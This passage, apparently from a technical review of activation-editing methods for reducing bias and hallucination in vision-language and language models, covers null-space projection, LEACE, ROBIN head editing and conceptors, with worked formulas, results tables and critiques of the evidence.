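Zhao and colleagues also found that the coordinates chosen for different attributes overlap, which they call severe entanglement. Gender and race share 37 of their 100 coordinates, age and gender share 31, and age and race share 20. But two random sets of 100 would also share about 20, so the overlap between age and race is no greater than expected by chance.

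The chosen coordinates also vary between datasets. Of the 100 most useful for gender on FairFace, 40 were also among the top 100 on FACET. This overlap is twice what would be expected by chance, but an edit designed on one dataset would still replace many coordinates that are less useful on the other.

Their alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), uses *iterative null-space projection*, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

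1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the image vectors.
2. Find the directions spanned by the classifier's weights.
3. Subtract each image vector's projection onto those directions.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until it does no better than chance or the method has removed a chosen number of directions.

SPD then adds back a neutral value along the removed directions. It trains a separate classifier to predict the attribute and averages the vectors of the images about which that classifier is least confident. If $\bar{x}$ is this average and the rows of $U$ are the removed directions, the complete edit is

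$$x' = x - U^\top U\,(x - \bar{x})$$

This is the reweighting formula with a weight of 0 along each removed direction, all other directions unchanged, and $\bar{x}$ in place of the usual mean.

The next table shows how well a new linear classifier predicts each attribute after an edit aimed at that attribute.

| Attribute | Unedited | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions | Chance |
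|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Race | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Age | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Removing five directions for one attribute makes that attribute much harder to predict and usually changes accuracy for the other two by less than a point. Removing ten affects the other two more. For example, removing ten *age* directions lowers gender accuracy to 55.5%, below the 59.3% that remains after removing ten *gender* directions. The later directions evidently aren't specific to one attribute.

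### Lower probe accuracy and fairer predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether SPD reduces bias in tasks on other datasets. On FACET, they measured the average difference between two demographic groups in how often the model predicts each of 52 occupations. SPD removed five directions. They did not compare SPD's directions across datasets, which they could have done with principal angles.

| Model | Accuracy: unedited | SFID | SPD | Gap in points: unedited | SFID | SPD |
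|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 11.08 | 9.63 | 9.55 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 52.2% | 52.1% | 51.3% | 11.60 | 10.15 | 9.94 |
| XVLM | 55.7% | 53.7% | 54.3% | 11.72 | 9.91 | 9.85 |

SPD lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points and reduces the gap by 14% to 16%. SFID reduces the gap almost as much, even though it leaves gender nearly as easy to predict as before. The differences between the two methods are far smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.8 points. How well a classifier can predict an attribute from the vectors is therefore a poor guide to how much the attribute affects the model's predictions. Most of the gap remains after either edit, perhaps because it comes from other features of the photographs, such as clothing or equipment.

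SPD's advantage is somewhat clearer when the model searches for images that match a caption. With ResNet-50 and captions that Zhao and colleagues had made gender-neutral, SPD reduced a measure of gender imbalance among the top 100 results from 0.188 to 0.118, while SFID reduced it to 0.141. The share of searches that ranked the correct image first fell only from 57.2% to 57.0% with SPD. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered that share to 55.3% and barely improved gender balance further.

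In image generation, the improvement was modest. With neutral prompts such as "a person who works as a film director", the more common gender made up an average of 83% of Stable Diffusion XL's images for each profession before the edit and 79% after. Each profession had only ten images, so even choosing each image's gender at random with equal odds would give an average of about 62%.

Adding back the neutral average raised accuracy on FACET by 0.3 to 1.3 points and left the gap almost unchanged. The added vector is the same for every image, like the mean that ResiDual leaves out, so it can't distinguish one person from another.

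### When a linear classifier cannot recover an attribute

Iterative null-space projection offers a guarantee only if it runs until a newly trained classifier fails, which may take many rounds. A method called LEACE achieves the same in a single step. It relies on a condition described in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026): linear erasure is perfect exactly when the covariance between the edited activation and the attribute is zero. For an attribute with two values, coded as $z = 0$ or $1$, the covariance is

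$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs with $z = 1$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean activations of the two groups. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the groups have the same mean.

When groups have the same mean activation, a linear classifier trained to distinguish them with any of the usual convex losses can't achieve a lower expected loss than by giving every input the same score. The classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, whose average over a group equals the score of the group's mean activation, so all the groups have the same average score whatever $w$ is. Because the loss is convex, spreading the scores around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

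Removing principal components of the activations doesn't necessarily make the group means equal, because PCA doesn't use the attribute labels. In the following example, two activations belong to group A and two to group B. The mean of all four is (0, 0), and the principal components are the horizontal and vertical axes, which explain 80% and 20% of the variance.

| Group | Activation | First component removed | After LEACE |
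|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| A | (−1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| B | (1, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| B | (−3, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |

Removing the first component doesn't work, because the sign of the second coordinate still separates the groups perfectly. Removing the second component instead doesn't work either, because the groups' mean first coordinates are 1 and −1. The difference between the groups lies along the diagonal (1, 1), which has a part in both components, so an engineer who can only delete principal components would have to delete both, which leaves nothing.

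LEACE makes the two groups identical in this example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its general formula:

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of its square root. Multiplying by this inverse rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the direction of the covariance with the attribute, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the method removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. In the example, the formula simplifies to

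$$x' = x - (0.2\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2)\,(1, 1)$$

Subtracting the ordinary projection onto (1, 1) would also make the group means equal, but it would move the points further, by a mean squared distance of 3.125 instead of 2. LEACE moves the points the least of any affine edit (a linear map plus an offset) that makes the means equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the activations have a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, in which case LEACE removes the component along the steering vector.

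If each input's attribute is known when the edit runs, an even simpler correction is to move each group's mean to the overall mean. *LEACE* (2023) derives this "oracle" version, which here subtracts (1, 1) from group A and adds it to group B. Most systems cannot use it because they have no gender label for the person in a new photograph.

The example also shows why null-space projection can need several rounds. A linear classifier trained on these four points has weights along (0.2, 0.8), which differs from the direction (1, 1) that separates the means. Projecting out the classifier's direction reduces the distance between the group means from 2.83 to 1.46, so a second classifier would still find a difference. The same probably happens in SPD, where gender remains 92.9% predictable after one direction is removed. LEACE would need to remove only one direction to equalise the gender means,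 at least on the data used to compute them.

The guarantee is restricted to linear classifiers, and it covers convex losses rather than accuracy. For example, if group A has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and group B has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but guessing B for every positive value is right two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks members of one group above the other.

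Equal means overall also do not imply equal means within each class. Men and women might have the same average activation across all photographs but different averages among doctors, with the opposite difference among nurses. A linear classifier trained only on photographs of doctors could then recover gender. Preventing this requires equalising the means separately for each profession, which needs labels for both profession and gender.

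### Subtracting caption components to reduce hallucination

Language can also bias a vision-language model. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL convert an image into a sequence of vectors and feed them to a language model along with the user's words. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, which researchers call *hallucination*. For example, a model shown a dining table may describe a cup that isn't there because tables and cups often occur together in text.

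Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, think this happens because training pushes the image vectors too close to the vectors for text. They take captions from the training data, embed their tokens and run PCA on the embeddings. This gives a mean $m$ and components $k_1, k_2, \dots$. They then edit each image vector $v$ as follows:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((v - m) \cdot k_i\big)\, k_i$$

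The leading components were nearly the same for several collections of captions, while later ones differed more. The leading components also seem to carry little specific meaning. When Saini and colleagues matched individual image patches to their closest words, the unedited vectors often matched punctuation or words such as "a" and "in", and the edited ones matched "bench", "doorway" or "refrigerator". These few examples fit Mu and Viswanath's finding that the leading components of word embeddings mostly encode word frequency.

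However, the formula doesn't quite fit the explanation. Because $m$ is the mean of the captions, every edited image vector has the same coordinates along the removed components as the average caption token. In those directions, the edit moves images onto the text average instead of away from it, and removes the variation between image vectors.

Saini and colleagues tested the edit on several benchmarks. POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are in an image, CHAIR and AMBER check generated descriptions for objects that aren't in the image, and MMBench tests general ability.

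| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE score | 87.3 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| AMBER: responses with a hallucination | 28.6% | 25.1% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| CHAIR: mentioned objects that are absent | 10.4% | 8.2% | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| CHAIR: captions with an absent object | 35.2% | 29.8% | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| CHAIR: real objects mentioned (recall) | 67.1% | 67.5% | 77.9% | 75.1% |
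| MMBench score | 81.1 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 63.7 |

These gains are useful for an edit that takes so little compute, and they match or beat those of most of the four competing methods, some of which have to run the model more than once. But the lead is often small, and on POPE the edit beats the best competitor by only 0.1 points with both models.

The fall in LLaVA's recall suggests that the edit removes some useful information along with the bias. If the number of real objects mentioned is proportional to recall, LLaVA makes about 23% fewer false mentions and 4% fewer true ones, so the edit does more than shorten the descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL's recall does not fall.

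The dining-table experiment would not reveal this drawback. Saini and colleagues chose images showing a table without the objects that usually go with it, and the edit cut false mentions of those objects by more than half on average. These images resemble the mismatched groups in Waterbirds, where the usual associations lead to wrong answers. A complete test would also include images of tables with cups on them, because the association between tables and cups can help the model detect a cup that is small or partly hidden.

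Saini and colleagues also report that a linear classifier recognises objects better from the edited vectors, and take this as a sign that the edit unmasks visual detail. But removing directions can't add information, since a linear classifier could already have ignored them. More likely, the edit makes the information easier to learn from a limited number of examples. That could still help the language model, which takes the same vectors as input.

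Applying a version of the edit during training gave further gains. Saini and colleagues retrained only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, while removing the top two caption components from its output. A language model scored the captions for accuracy. On satellite images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 74.7, compared with 72.3 after the same training without the edit, and LLaVA scored 65.4, compared with 63.5.

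None of these experiments shows that the benefit depends on removing *caption* components in particular. The tests on Qwen2.5-VL varied the number of components removed and the layer, but always removed caption components. Removing the top two components of the image vectors instead, or two random directions with as much variance, would show whether the benefit comes from removing a bias towards language or from damping a few dominant directions.

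## Removing a gender subspace from the attention heads of language models

Some of the edits to CLIP removed whole attention heads, while others removed a few directions from its final vector. ROBIN (Repair Of Bias via INtervention) combines the two approaches by selecting a few heads and removing four directions from the output of each. Jahan tested it on BERT, GPT-2 and their compressed versions, DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2. The BERT models fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, while the GPT-2 models predict each word from the words before it.

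### Ranking the heads

The ranking uses WinoBias, a 2018 collection of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called the nurse because he was late". Jahan swaps every gendered pronoun for its opposite, which gives 1,584 pairs. A sentence's score, $p$, is the probability the model assigns to the pronoun, or the geometric mean of the probabilities if there are several pronouns.

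For each sentence, ROBIN measures how strongly the loss, $-\log p$, would respond to a small change in where a head attends. This is the size of the gradient with respect to the head's attention weights, $g_h$. The ranking combines the average of $g_h$ over all sentences, $G_h$, with the average of its square, $C_h$:

$$F_h = z(G_h) + z(C_h)$$

Here $z$ subtracts the mean over all heads and divides by the standard deviation. $C_h$ is meant to identify heads that respond strongly to only a few sentences. But $C_h$ equals $G_h^2$ plus the variance of $g_h$, so the two averages usually rank the heads in nearly the same order.

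The score averages over the "he" and "she" versions without comparing them. A high score therefore means a head affects how well the model predicts pronouns, which is not the same as bias. For example, a head that tracks who the sentence is about could rank highly. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, raises a related objection to methods that use sentence pairs, including Jahan's. If only one word differs within each pair, a head's response to gender can't be distinguished from its response to that word. Jahan calls the selected heads candidate locations and doesn't claim that they cause the bias.

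### Removing four directions from each head

The edit itself has four steps:

1. Run the model on up to 400 pairs and average each selected head's output over the positions of the pronouns. This gives one vector for each version of the sentence.
2. Subtract one vector from the other, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$.
3. Take the four right singular vectors of $D$ with the largest singular values as the rows of $V$.
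4. On new text, replace the head's output $x$ at every token with $x' = x - V^\top V x$.

In these models, each head outputs 64 numbers before the output matrix is applied, and the edit removes 4 of these 64 dimensions. Jahan chose four after trying one, two, four and eight on BERT. Using only one direction would resemble the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

Jahan's description includes no centring, and centring can change which direction an edit removes. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean, (3, 0), is the average effect of changing the pronoun. Without centring, the leading singular vector is (1, 0), the direction of that average effect. Centring would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the leading vector would be (0, 1), so an edit that removed only that direction would miss the average effect completely. Without centring, the order within a pair also doesn't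 matter, because flipping the sign of a row leaves $D^\top D$ unchanged.

The differences must come from text in which the model can read the pronoun, because hiding the pronouns from BERT would make the two sentences identical. But the bias measure concerns the model's prediction before it sees the pronoun. ROBIN therefore assumes that the same directions carry both a pronoun's gender and an occupation's influence on the prediction.

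Jahan measured a slowdown of 7% to 11% with 20 heads. An engineer could avoid it by multiplying the projection into each head's output matrix once, since the edit is linear and the same for every token.

### Results with 20 heads

The *WinoBias gap* is the average absolute difference between the scores of the two versions, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = 100 \times \operatorname{mean}_i\, \lvert p_i - p_i' \rvert$$

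Here $p_i$ is the score of the original sentence in pair $i$, and $p_i'$ is the score after the pronouns are swapped.

Jahan also measured language-modelling performance on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper calls the figures losses, but they are perplexities (the exponential of the average loss per token), and lower is better. They are not comparable between the BERT and GPT-2 models, which predict words in different ways.

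The table compares ROBIN with zeroing whole heads. Jahan zeroed the top 20 heads ranked by $G_h$ alone or $C_h$ alone. The table shows a range where the two rankings gave different results.

| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, zeroing | Gap, ROBIN | Loss, unedited | Loss, zeroing | Loss, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73–27.08 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43–15.93 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
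| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.18–4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 250.00–311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by 36% on GPT-2 and by more than half on the other three models. The loss rose by at most 7.2%, and on BERT it fell slightly. Zeroing reduced the gap more than ROBIN did on the two compressed models, but it nearly doubled the loss on DistilBERT and at least nearly doubled it on DistilGPT-2.

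Editing 8 or 10 heads already achieved much of the reduction. Editing only one may do little, since *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which debiasing a single BERT head had a minimal effect.

### The same heads with a different edit

ROBIN and the zeroing methods use different rankings as well as different edits, so either difference could explain the results. Jahan argues that the edit is responsible, because the three rankings are similar. Any two have a rank correlation above 0.9 and share 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads.

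The case is even stronger than Jahan makes it for DistilBERT and GPT-2. On both models, zeroing gave exactly the same figures with either ranking, so $G_h$ and $C_h$ almost certainly selected the same 20 heads. If so, each of those heads scores higher than every other head on both averages, and therefore on their sum, so ROBIN must have selected the same heads too. Zeroing these heads raised the loss by 86% on DistilBERT and 35% on GPT-2, while ROBIN raised it by 7% and 6%.

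The comparison is harder to interpret on BERT. Switching between the two nearly identical rankings changed the gap after zeroing by more than 6 points, while ROBIN's lead over the better of the two results is only 1.6 points. Zeroing with ROBIN's own ranking would show how much of that lead comes from the edit.

Removing 4 of a head's dimensions should do less damage than removing all 64, so showing that the choice of directions matters would require a comparison with random directions. Zeroing a head can also do more damage than mean ablation. Comparing the methods at 20 heads each favours ROBIN where zeroing reduces the gap further. On DistilGPT-2, for example, zeroing fewer heads might match ROBIN's gap of 6.95 with much less damage than the table shows for zeroing 20.

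### A smaller gap can mean less confidence

The gap is a difference between probabilities, so it shrinks if the model becomes less confident in both pronouns. In this invented example, two quite different edits get the same score:

| | "he" | "she" | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| Less confident | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| More balanced | 0.45 | 0.35 | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

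The less confident model still prefers "he" three to one. It has only moved probability to other words.

The WikiText-2 results don't rule this out, because pronouns are a small share of the text. If one token in a hundred were a gendered pronoun and its probability fell to a quarter of its original value, the average loss would rise by $0.01 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.014, and perplexity would rise by 1.4%, well below the rise that Jahan measured on three of the models.

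Switching off neurons in larger models has a similar effect. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) set the 50 neurons most responsible for stereotyped gender predictions in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. On prompts about stereotypes, such as one about a nurse, the average gap between masculine and feminine words fell by about two thirds, from 21.8 to 7.5 points. But the stereotyped word was still about twice as likely as its opposite (47.0% against 23.8%, compared with 67.7% against 28.9% before). Most of the lost probability went to neutral words such as "they", whose share rose from 3.4% to 29.2%.

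A shift to "they" may be welcome for a nurse whose gender is unknown, but the gap also fell from 43.8 to 18.0 points on prompts that state the person's gender, where the model should prefer one pronoun. The probability of the correct word dropped from 91.5% to 79.9%. Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and factual knowledge of gender are severely entangled in these neurons. The same check would be useful for ROBIN, since its directions come from the general difference between "he" and "she", and removing them could also shrink the gap in sentences that begin "The woman said that", where a large gap is correct.

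### Stereotypes and a general preference for "he"

The gap also doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a general preference for one pronoun. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 in sentences about both mechanics and nurses, its gap is 40, even though the occupation doesn't affect the probabilities.

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, show that this is a practical problem. Llama-3.1-8B associates "good at math" more with girls than with boys, by 0.33 in average log-probability per token, but it also associates "bad at math" more with girls, by 0.48. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves a slight association between boys and being good at math, the opposite of what the first comparison suggested. Across the models and languages they tested, 17% to 30% of stereotypes gave such contradictory results.

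A version of their measure for pronouns could compare sentences that differ only in the occupation:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{mechanic})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{mechanic})} - \log \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{nurse})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse})}$$

A general preference for "he" cancels out. A loss of confidence that scales down the probabilities of both pronouns by the same factor also cancels out, because the ratios stay the same.

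Even with a better measure, the edit would have to be tested on new sentences, because Jahan uses WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and evaluate the edit. Jahan acknowledges that the edit may be specialised to these sentences. Holding back some of the pairs might not be enough. WinoBias contains stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of the same sentence that differ in the pronoun, so swapping pronouns probably produces many pairs twice, in opposite order. A pair left out of the 400 could therefore duplicate one of them.

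### StereoSet gives no clear support

Jahan's second test of bias is StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical completion of a sentence with an anti-stereotypical one. It covers gender, race, profession and religion. The *stereotype score* is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference.

Jahan describes the changes as inconsistent across models and categories, but the overall scores all moved slightly away from 50: from 54.75 to 55.75 on BERT, 56.32 to 57.03 on DistilBERT, 60.16 to 61.68 on GPT-2, and 61.87 to 62.63 on DistilGPT-2. These changes are small for a test with 2,106 pairs, where a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. There is also no obvious reason for an edit based on "he" and "she" to affect stereotypes about religion. Still, the scores provide no evidence that the improvement on WinoBias extends to stereotypes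 in general.

A score of 50 isn't necessarily good either, because a model that chooses at random would get it. StereoSet therefore includes a third, unrelated option for each sentence. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language-modelling score, which measures how often the model prefers a relevant option to the unrelated one, and a combined score that includes both this and the stereotype score. Jahan reports only the stereotype score and uses WikiText-2 to detect damage to the model.

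StereoSet also has problems. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) reviewed its gender sentences using a list of 22 pitfalls that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2021. One item contrasts a "young" grandfather with an "old" one, which concerns age rather than gender. Another contrasts a "nurturing" mother with a "masculine" one, which changes the trait instead of the person's gender.

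They then compared StereoSet with CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark, on BERT and related models. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.325, which was not statistically significant. Correcting or removing bad items raised the correlation to 0.447. StereoSet contains mostly stereotypes about personality traits and CrowS-Pairs mostly stereotypes about behaviour, and balancing these types raised the correlation to 0.667. The benchmarks therefore disagree partly because they measure different things, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

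*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that changing the year or audience in the prompt can change how often a model chooses the stereotype, so a score from one fixed setting is a less reliable guide to how the model behaves in use.

### Whole heads in larger language models

Jahan's models date from 2018 and 2019, and the largest has about 124 million parameters. Most evidence from larger models concerns removing whole heads. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They zeroed heads that scored highly for answers choosing a group but not for answers declining to choose, and reported that unfairness fell by 40% to 49%.

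Alam could not reproduce this on the same models. The method's description was ambiguous, so Alam tried two ways of selecting the heads. On Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76.2% to 77.5% with one selection and to 87.3% with the other. On Llama, one selection raised it from 70.8% to 79.5%. The other appeared to lower it to 58.2%, but 31% of the answers could no longer be classified, so the edit had damaged the model rather than made it fairer.

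With randomly chosen heads from the same layers, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% on Qwen and from 60% to 89% on Llama. A single random control, which is common in this research, could therefore make almost any selection of heads look good or bad.

When Alam zeroed heads that scored highly for *declining* to choose, 8 answers on Qwen and 13 on Llama changed from fair to unfair, and none changed the other way, so an insensitive test alone does not explain the failure to replicate. But Alam selected heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and used compressed versions of the models, so a full-scale replication could still find an effect.

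Broken models can also look fair on other measures. *Attention Pruning* (2025) searches for combinations of heads to remove. Alam points out that, in one of its comparisons, removing heads at random gave the best bias score but made perplexity about a million times higher.

### Removing directions in larger language models

The closest large-scale counterpart to ROBIN's edit modifies the residual stream instead of individual heads. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on hiring decisions, using real résumés with names that suggested different races or genders. Once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these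 differences.

For each attribute, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector $u$. For one attribute, the edit is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along $u$. They applied the edits for race and gender at every layer and token. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

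ROBIN sets the coordinate along each removed direction to zero rather than to a midpoint, which can be a much larger change. If the two groups average 102 and 98 along $u$, moving both to the midpoint shifts them by 2, while removing the direction shifts them by about 100. In early tests, removing the directions worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may explain this. Even when the coordinates were moved to the midpoint instead, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points on Gemma-3 12B, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points on the other three models.

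Their evidence avoids two of the main weaknesses in Jahan's. They derived the directions from short synthetic scenarios but tested the edit on real résumés, so it had to work on new material. They also measured decisions rather than the probability of a pronoun. The edit reduced bias even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points, so the models weren't simply accepting or rejecting everyone.

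Such generalisation is not guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who removed a race subspace from two smaller models in 2025. The removal roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

How well these edits work also depends on the kind of bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) subtracted similar directions from reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. This reduced biases related to an answer's length, position and expressions of uncertainty, but was much less effective against sycophancy and preferences for particular models' styles. They suggest that fairness may also be too complex for a linear edit. The hiring results are a counterexample, at least for yes-or-no decisions about two races and two genders.

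## Conceptors and spectral editing, two rules for setting the weights in language models

ROBIN gives each direction in a selected head a weight of 0 or 1. ResiDual allows any weight but must learn the weights from labelled images. A formula can also compute graded weights directly from recorded activations. Conceptors set each weight by how much the activations vary along its direction. Spectral editing sets the weights by how the activations vary together with examples of good and bad behaviour.

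### How a conceptor sets its weights

Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. To build one for a language model, an engineer records $n$ activations while the model performs some task, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $X$, and computes

$$R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}, \qquad C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

The edit multiplies each new activation by $C$. The engineer chooses $\alpha$, a positive number called the *aperture*. $R$ is like a covariance matrix, but computed without subtracting the mean.

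Because $R$ is symmetric, it equals $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_k)\,U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are its principal directions and the $\sigma_k$ are its eigenvalues. Adding $\alpha^{-2} I$ adds $\alpha^{-2}$ to every eigenvalue and leaves the directions unchanged. Inverting the result and multiplying by $R$ gives

$$C = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k + \alpha^{-2}}\right) U^\top$$

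A conceptor applies the reweighting formula without the mean and gives each direction a weight of $\sigma/(\sigma + \alpha^{-2})$. This weight minimises $\sigma(1-w)^2 + \alpha^{-2} w^2$, where the first term is the error from shrinking that direction in the recorded activations and the second is a penalty on large weights.

| Eigenvalue $\sigma$ | Weight, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Weight, $\alpha = 1$ | Weight, $\alpha = 10$ |
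|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.909 |

A large aperture keeps nearly everything, while a small one shrinks every direction, giving each a weight roughly proportional to its eigenvalue. People therefore usually multiply the result by a strength $\beta$ to restore its size.

If the recorded activations have no component along a direction, its eigenvalue is 0 and so is its weight, whatever the aperture. A conceptor built from 200 activations therefore deletes everything outside the 200 or fewer dimensions they span. It keeps the large mean of the residual stream, since in uncentred data the mean usually accounts for most of the largest eigenvalue.

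### Conceptors against steering vectors in 2024

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) tested this on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. The tasks, taken from Eric Todd and colleagues, were simple conversions, such as turning a word into its opposite or a country into its capital. Postmus and Abreu gave each model prompts with worked examples ("hot:cold, old:") and recorded the last token's activation at one layer. They averaged these activations to get the steering vector, computed the conceptor $C$ from the same activations, and applied it as $h' = \beta C h$.

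They also tested both methods with mean-centring, the step that improved ojorgensen's steering vectors. The table gives accuracy on GPT-J.

| Task | Steering | Steering, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
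| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

Conceptors also did best on every task with GPT-NeoX. The figures are the best over all layers and settings, which favours conceptors a little because they have two settings to tune and steering has one. This advantage is unlikely to explain leads of more than 20 points on the first three tasks. But Postmus and Abreu did not check what else the edit changed, and a lot of damage would not show up in one-word answers.

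A conceptor $C$ takes as much memory as a square weight matrix, about 67 MB for activations of 4,096 numbers. Postmus and Abreu suggest avoiding the extra computation of applying it by multiplying $C$ into the next attention layer's matrices. This isn't quite the same edit, because the unedited residual stream would still bypass that layer and reach the later ones.

### Combining conceptors with AND, OR and NOT

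Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors:

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

NOT turns a weight of 0.9 into 0.1, so it suppresses the strongest directions. On word embeddings, this is a gradual version of Mu and Viswanath's method, which deletes the top components. OR adds the correlation matrices behind two conceptors and computes a new conceptor from the sum. If the two conceptors have the same principal directions, the operations act on each direction separately, as in this table for $\alpha = 1$.

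| Eigenvalues | Separate weights | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 9 and 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

AND keeps a direction only if both conceptors do, and OR keeps it if either does. The analogy with logic is loose. In the first row, combining a conceptor with itself changes the weight from 0.90 to 0.82 with AND and to 0.95 with OR, whereas in logic "A and A" is A.

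Postmus and Abreu used AND to combine two conceptors for each of three compound tasks on GPT-J, such as giving the French for a word's opposite. The combined conceptors worked better than the average of two steering vectors on all three tasks. On the French antonym task, they also worked better than a steering vector computed from examples of the compound task itself.

### A larger test in 2026

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) moved from single words to open-ended text, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depressive language, each from 100 pairs of sentences. For each conceptor, they pooled sentences from both ends of the scale, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment.

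With pooled data, swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" leaves $R$ unchanged, so the conceptor contains no information about which end is the target. For sentiment on the Gemma models, its ten leading directions capture at least 95% of the difference between the two ends. But because reweighting only scales what is already in the activations, this doesn't establish Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' claim that the conceptor can still do anything a steering vector can.

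Their political experiment fits this, since the conceptor seems to have strengthened the smaller model's existing lean. On multiple-choice questions, that model picked the left-leaning answer 70% of the time before the edit and 84% after it.

The main comparison uses the *win ratio*, which is how often a classifier scores an edited answer higher than the unedited one on the target scale. A win ratio of 0.5 means no effect. The table covers 500 new prompts and shows the better of two additive baselines.

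| Concept | 2B, conceptor | 2B, best baseline | 9B, conceptor | 9B, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
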